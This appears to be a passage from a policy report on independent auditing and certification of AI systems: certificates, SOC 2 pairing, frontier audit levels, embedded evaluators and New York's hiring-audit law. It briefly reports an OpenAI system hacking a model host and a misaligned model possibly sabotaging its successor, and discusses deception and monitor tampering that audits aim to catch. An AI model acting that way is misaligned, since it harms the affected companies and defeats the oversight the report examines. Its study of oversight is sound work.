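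In August 2026 KPMG (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, announced a certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent-based platform that it had built. The platform underwent more than 900 technical tests, including attempts at prompt injection and checks for invented answers and harmful content. If an agent passed all 900 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 900, or 0.33%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, an agent that carried out 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 33 times a day. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble a random sample of the agent's real work, but an attacker will look for inputs that the testers did not try.

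Quarterly retests reduce the longest gap between tests from twelve months to three. A vendor that changes its underlying model every month could still release two versions between tests with no outside testing. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, since AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and leaves the choice to the vendor. Zeltser adds that vendors can meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone.

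AIUC-1 has weaker outside supervision than ISO/IEC 42001 because AIUC itself, rather than a national body, accredits the auditors. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and Sensiba (2026) announced in November 2026 that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation. Both firms can therefore sell the same developer an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and an AIUC-1 audit. This saves the developer from explaining its systems to two sets of auditors, but it also means the auditor loses more revenue if the client leaves.

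### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with a more established organisation, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, and described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

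In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accounting firm gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is required. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. Many large companies already demand one from their software suppliers.

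Through the partnership, AIUC can supply the tests of agent behaviour that SOC 2 lacks. The partnership also addresses a weakness in AIUC-1, which has no outside authority over its auditors. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports are bound by professional rules on independence, are reviewed periodically by other accountants and can lose their licences. These controls have not prevented poor SOC 2 reports, and they don't cover the tests that AIUC runs itself.

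| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's AI management system | A service company's controls | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Examiner | A certifier | A licensed accounting firm | AIUC for the technical tests, an auditor for other evidence |
| Supervision of the examiner | A national accreditor, if the certifier is accredited | Licensing boards and review by other accountants | AIUC |
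| Required tests of AI behaviour by the examiner | None | None | Before certification and every quarter |
| Result | A three-year certificate with annual surveillance | A report and an opinion | A certificate with an annual audit |

The SOC 2 criteria are also due to change. The AICPA has published a draft revision and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Buyers who compare reports over the next few years may therefore need to check which version each auditor used.

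### The White House accord

Customers created most of the demand for these audits. The US government added political pressure on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have under the accord. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company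 fixes the problems they find.

The accord creates no legal duty, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start".

It also contained no dates until the companies met the administration's task force on 3 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that each of the six agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each is also to form its internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by that day. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.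 The audits have no completion date, and the consequences of missing a deadline remain unclear, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

The order of these deadlines is awkward because auditors need criteria to audit against, yet the companies have to hire them a month before their own minimum standards are due. Hiring early might help if auditors point out vague standards before the companies adopt them. But an auditor that helps write the standards would later be judging its own advice, which the rules for accredited certifiers are meant to prevent.

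### Who counts as an independent auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without saying who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm to confirm that its written controls exist, while the other gives a technical team months with an unreleased model. Desai also describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, tests controls it helped to design and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

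Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of the auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman was the first firm accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and for AIUC-1, so strict entry rules could give it an advantage over evaluators that know more about frontier models but lack such credentials. She acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Her commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the remedies, but it has little bearing on the objection, because the phrase "auditor or evaluator" can cover very different kinds of firm.

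The industry may write the missing definitions itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could set qualifications for auditors much faster than Congress, but it would also let the audited companies influence how demanding those qualifications are.

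### Shortages in the audit market

A good definition of a qualified auditor helps only if enough firms can meet it. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology examined this problem in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which employed an estimated 12,500 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assurance firms made up a relatively small part of that market. The Department wanted the industry to grow and hoped it could contribute more than £18.8 billion by 2035, so the weaknesses it acknowledged deserve some weight.

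The first was quality. Existing certificates of competence in AI assurance were hard to judge, and UKAS had accredited none of the organisations that issued them. The Department also cited a World Privacy Forum report which suggested that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Even an independent and conscientious auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if it relies on a bad metric.

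Skills were scarce because auditing combines several professions. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and technical standards and, according to research with the Alan Turing Institute, be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society. Assurance firms trained their own staff because outside courses were expensive and often of little practical use. Developers also want to hire people who understand advanced models, which makes the shortage worse.

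The Department preferred to start with professional certification or registration for individual auditors. It considered the market too immature to get the full benefit from accrediting assurance firms or certifying their methods. For comparison, it pointed to the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. A developer could replace an AI model before a process that slow had certified it. More certifiers have since gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which helps with certifying management systems, but there is still a shortage of people who can test models.

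Access to information may be the hardest problem for audits that the developer pays for. Depending on the job, an auditor might need only governance documents, or might need the training data and the model's parameters. The Department found that firms withheld information to protect commercial secrets or because they prioritized releasing products. Some feared that sharing too much would create security risks. One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an evaluator can test a model without either side exposing its confidential material. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

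Enclaves make access safer, but a developer can still refuse it. None of the commitments the six American companies made in December covers access, so each auditor will have to negotiate with its client over what it may see.

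## The case for auditors whom the developer neither controls nor can easily replace

An auditor has good reason not to press too hard if it must negotiate access with the client that pays it and hopes for another contract next year. Critics of the paid mark agree that outsiders should examine AI developers, but they think an audit is worth buying only if the auditor can fail the client and stay in business. They therefore want outside rules on who appoints and pays the auditor, and on what it may see and publish.

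Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). They compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental regulation and health, and found wide differences in their design. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold the makers and users of algorithms to account, and that accountability would also depend heavily on the institutions around the auditor.

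Rules on appointment matter most to an auditor with few clients. In the earlier invented example, an auditor with three clients had nothing to gain from honesty, because it would lose one client whether it failed a bad developer or was caught passing it. Suppose a rule fixes the auditor's term, so that it has only a one-in-ten chance of losing a client it fails. The auditor then does better by being honest if the chance of being caught exceeds 10%. If a regulator assigned the auditor and the client could not dismiss it, any chance of being caught would make honesty the better choice.

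Rules on how auditors are paid are not enough without rules on their access to models. Frontier developers take part in evaluations voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may need to stay on good terms with developers to see future models. An evaluator that charges nothing could still soften a report to keep its access.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a system with such rules. Its auditors would examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about the developer. A company might submit its best-behaved product while running a riskier research model internally. Or it might protect its public service well but leave the stored model exposed, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

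The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside testing of several model versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
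| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
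| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

A clean report means something different at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so a clean report means only that a few weeks of tests found nothing alarming. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Only the top two levels are designed to catch a company that tries to deceive its auditor, and neither was feasible when the paper appeared. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in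 early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

### Rules for independence, and someone to enforce them

The independence rules become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor must disclose its conflicts of interest. An AAL-2 auditor must also disclose its terms of engagement, draw its revenue from a range of clients, and observe cooling-off periods for staff who move between it and the companies it audits. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

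Under the general rules, lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit, and anyone else on the audit must disclose any shares they own. Audit firms must keep audits separate from consulting, and their fees may not depend on the result. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, much as a financial auditor may qualify its opinion when it cannot get the evidence it needs.

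Limits on fee dependence are harder to apply in AI than in accounting. Rules elsewhere typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and earned the same from each would get about 17% of its fees from every client, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, and note that auditors could stay below it more easily if they had other business.

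Somebody also has to check the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's books, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But that threat did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the books. After Enron and other scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

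Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit that would write auditing standards, subject to final government approval. It would also accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw their credentials. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reach the same conclusion. To keep the AI and auditing industries from capturing the body, its board would include many people from outside both, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

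The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models, and of AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. These organisations could gain from a rule requiring every developer to be audited. That is less of a reason to doubt the independence rules, which would restrict the same organisations.

### Who else could pay

At present, philanthropy and the AI companies themselves fund most of the organisations that assess frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues consider four other payers, which could also be combined:

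- Insurers, which lose money when they underestimate a risk and so have a reason to want accurate reports.
- A pool of money that a regulator administers.
- Business customers in regulated or high-stakes sectors.
- A levy on the whole industry, which an industry body or an independent organisation would manage.

They think the first two deserve particular attention because neither payer depends on keeping the audited company happy. But they expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, which concern regulators most. Each customer would still prefer to let the others pay.

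A levy would leave the cost with developers but break the link between a particular fee and a particular verdict, provided that developers did not control the fund. The levy could be small. If developers had a combined revenue of $50 billion (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million, enough for ten audits at $5 million each.

Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these payers, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. The best-known test of such a change, an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, comes from another industry. Their plan is therefore incomplete, since AAL-3 requires a payer other than the developer. They called for progress on the question by the end of 2026.

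At least one developer accepts the criticism. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic agreed in September to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but said pooled or government funding would be better.

### What the laws of 2026 leave open

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. California's SB 53 does not require such audits. According to the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that advises legislators on AI bills, the Illinois act also sets rules for access and for keeping and publishing the results.

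A developer in Illinois can therefore no longer avoid an audit by declining to buy one. But neither the Transparency Coalition's summary nor StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions a public body that assigns auditors or a fund that pays them. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that finds a client noncompliant could still lose next year's contract to a competitor.

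California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI models and systems. It calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set the standards and procedures for these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The outline of SB 813 does not settle how developers will choose or pay their verifiers, though the working groups could address both questions.

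Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. At the federal level, there is a discussion draft, a text legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It is not binding, so federal law leaves it to companies to choose and pay their auditors.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

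In the meantime, the two best-known frontier developers made their own arrangements. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

The case for such deep access is that some dangers appear long before a model goes on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that year's Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI system hacked a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the developer's employees are using might also sabotage its successor. Apollo is an evaluator and wants to do this work itself, but the argument about timing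 doesn't depend on who does it.

The companies were more cautious in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that their trade secrets would be exposed.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes the results, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by or at the direction of frontier companies' employees. It does use significant amounts of free computing on the companies' models.

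Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a first test of these terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves. This is a serious limitation because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

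OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, likewise says that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's.

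| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free computing | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Access | Employee-like, for a team of six | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests and records; OpenAI decides on any requests for more |
| Control of the report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
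| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | That they occurred, and whether findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

If Apollo is right that serious risks arise before release, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes much of the public value of embedding. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether the findings called for action.

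Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the team had skipped a safety check, Apollo would need records or OpenAI's confirmation before it could report this. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

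The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside assessment. Under ISO's definitions, it would be first-party work if OpenAI controls it.

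Both companies have loosened the link between an evaluator's income and its verdict, at least for METR and Transluce, but they still control which evaluators come in and how long they stay. A month before Anthropic announced the METR team, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. He said that METR had too few staff, had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and was too close to the company. As evidence of that closeness, he quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

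The October terms address part of this concern because they prevent Anthropic from vetoing a report. They do not give METR the authority of a bank supervisor, whom a bank cannot dismiss after a bad report. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR, and the Illinois law does not change that unless it also restricts a developer's freedom to switch auditors.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

Critics of stronger audits object first to their cost. The expense is small for the largest developers. For a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, and AAL-3 audits at $5 million a year would cost 1%. But a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend at least 6% of it on an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small firms might decide not to launch a product. Lawmakers can avoid much of this harm by requiring audits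 only above a threshold, although a small company with a dangerous model would then be exempt.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Reuters reported that the companies feared evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals, and had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. But an outsider may need information that a company regards as a trade secret to judge the risk. Supporters of independent audits reply that companies planning a merger handle the same difficulty by letting a "clean team" see confidential records and keeping its members away from decisions where the information would give them a conflict of interest. An auditor could work similarly, on the company's premises and under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration or, once one exists, to an outside standard-setting body. Transluce can take such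 disputes only to OpenAI's executives and the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, raises a deeper worry about confidential audits in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She doubts that anyone can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that others cannot inspect. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), likewise finds it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. For these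 reasons, even an auditor with no conflicts of interest can be wrong. The best reply is that people inside the companies are well placed to develop better methods, but other researchers can build on that work only if the companies allow enough of it to be published.

There are also few people who can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised evaluators and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, and that Apollo had 15 to 20 people. If Apollo is still that size, its pilot at OpenAI will occupy 30% to 40% of its staff for four months.

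Strict independence rules would make the shortage of auditors worse, because many experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working for two developers at once, which would divide this small group further. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors and letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors, while a lead auditor without such ties takes responsibility for the conclusions. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small firm may turn down the riskiest clients if it could not afford a lawsuit over a critical report.

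## The case that AI safety marks are premature or misleading

Declarations, paid marks and stricter audits all need a standard to check developers against, although their supporters disagree about who should do the checking. Industry bodies and critics of industry both doubt that a good enough standard exists. Industry bodies worry that firms will have to pay for unreliable audits, while critics of industry worry that firms will willingly buy weak audits as a cheap way to look trustworthy.

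### Standards first

BSA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, the bill that set up California's registry of AI auditors. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, the Chamber's witness called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing, reports that she warned a registry without such standards would encourage audits of inconsistent quality and "breed distrust". A registry gives official standing to every auditor on it. If the state cannot tell good auditors from bad ones, listing both makes them look alike, and the cheaper auditors will probably win the business.

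International bodies such as ISO usually write a standard only after experts have done the technical groundwork, and US federal policy favours their standards over national ones. BSA also argued that California was bypassing this process, and that standards for a single state are even worse than those for a single country. If ten states each had their own scheme, a developer might pay for ten audits of mostly the same controls.

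People who would not have to pay for the audits share some of BSA's doubts. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought the market was too immature to benefit fully from accrediting AI assurance firms, and Ajeya Cotra of METR questions whether the science is advanced enough yet for the work to be called "auditing".

Waiting may not produce the standards, which weakens the argument. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's panel observed that certifiers delay building tools and training staff until they see likely demand. A legal requirement is one of the few things that reliably creates that demand. California has also left some time for standards to develop. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, and auditors must register before assessing compliance with state law only from that date.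 OpenAI, which BSA listed as a member in 2025, supported both AB 1405 and its companion, SB 813, while urging Congress to adopt national requirements.

### Audit-washing

A firm that wants credibility more than scrutiny can choose a narrow question, pay someone to examine it and publicise the favourable answer. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), Goodman and Tréhu call this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. They support audits of algorithms but argue that a bad audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to prevent.

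When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had violated federal wiretapping laws. This kind of assessment compares a firm with its own goals, so a firm can pass it and still break the law. ISO/IEC 42001 has some of the same weakness, because each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

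Facebook's civil rights audit went wrong in a different way. The auditors were independent and outspoken, but nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as failure, or what Facebook would have to do about it. The company commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In their final report in 2020, the auditors strongly criticized the company and described some of its decisions about President Trump's posts as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would not make "every change they call for".

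Goodman and Tréhu conclude that any audit scheme has to settle who does the audit, what it covers, what it is for and how it is done. Facebook's audit was clear only about who did it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises a similar worry about current proposals, that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

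### How much is settled

Industry bodies want fewer compulsory audits for now and their critics want more demanding ones, but both assume that auditors have few settled standards to certify against. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a scoping review published in August 2026, offers some evidence for this. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits of how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with other systems and with the people around them. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58.

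About two-thirds of the 58 documents only conceptualised or proposed an audit, without applying an existing method. The proposals included more than 28 different approaches, and the documents covered 33 different qualities, from robustness to trust. Fewer than 5% (two documents at most) referred to an established standard or certification. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of the audits had no independent outside auditor.

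These figures make the field look less settled than it is. Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 and AIUC-1 appeared. They also excluded standards from ISO and the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, as inaccessible or underdeveloped. Without these two major standards bodies, the review can't establish that there are no standards, but it does show that researchers had few tried methods for auditing whole systems. The EU's experience is similar. Its first harmonised standard for AI covers quality management, while those for most properties of the system remain unfinished.

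An auditor can already check a developer's risk management against a published standard, but has much less basis for judging whether the developer's system is safe.

### Parts and wholes

Existing methods mostly assess the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57% of the measures used for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Aerospace auditors, by contrast, test the whole system for system-level faults. Davis and colleagues use the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, to show what can happen when system-level testing falls short. The control software had gone into service without adequate review of how it worked with the rest of the aircraft, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

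Suppose a hospital uses one model to summarise patients' records and another to calculate drug doses from the summaries. Both pass their own tests, but the first writes a patient's weight in pounds and the second reads the number as kilograms. A certificate for either model would be accurate, but patients would receive more than twice the right dose. Small errors also accumulate without such a mismatch. If an agent's task takes ten steps and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes the task without an error only about 90% of the time.

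Auditors may be unable to examine a whole system because different companies own its parts. The outside auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, could not get the access they needed to examine how several of its tools worked together, so they audited only one product. About three-quarters of the audits in the review were internal.

### How a certificate ages

Even an audit of the whole system covers only the version that was tested. The supplier may later replace the underlying model, the developer may rewrite the model's standing instructions, or a customer may connect a new tool. For example, a chatbot that passed a test for harmful answers poses new risks once it can send emails.

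Suppose, as an invented example, that each change to an AI system has a 2% chance of making the audit's conclusion false, independently of the others, and that nobody retests. After *k* changes, the chance that the conclusion still holds is 0.98 to the power *k*. With one change a week, that is 92% after four weeks, 77% after a quarter and 35% after a year, when an annual certificate would expire. For a factory that made only two such changes a year, the chance after a year would be 96%.

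### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day.

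The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the share of applicants whom the tool selects or scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. The required audit also doesn't cover age or disability. As Cen and Alur pointed out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

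In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested compliance a few months after the law took effect. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the definition did not cover theirs. An employer can be exempt if its recruiters give the tool's score less weight than some other criterion, even when a competitor using the same software is not exempt. Of 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

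Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it, and one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. An employer that published such a ratio risked a discrimination case that could cost far more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

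Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable result in a larger collection. *Auditing the Audits* covers all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of these included at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with nine ratios in 386, because a single audit contains many ratios. Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor had used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores.

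Missing data was a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, women would have the highest selection rate, and the men's ratio would be 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each published ratio could fall if everyone with missing data belonged to the group it described, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that this assumption was extreme, and under a milder one the figure was 28%.

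The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, yet three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its consumer agency has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

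Unsettled standards explain part of this record. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison. Auditors who can't agree on how to calculate a ratio will find it even harder to agree on whether a frontier model might deceive its users.

The law's more damaging faults, however, were that employers decided whether it covered them, they could hide bad results at little risk, and the city barely checked. A better technical standard would not have fixed these faults, which had little to do with immature science. Industry lobbying had also helped to shape the law's definition of a covered tool, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. Instead of audits, BSA prefers impact assessments that companies carry out themselves, which would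 give firms at least as much discretion as New York did.

### Conditions, retests and certificates for practices

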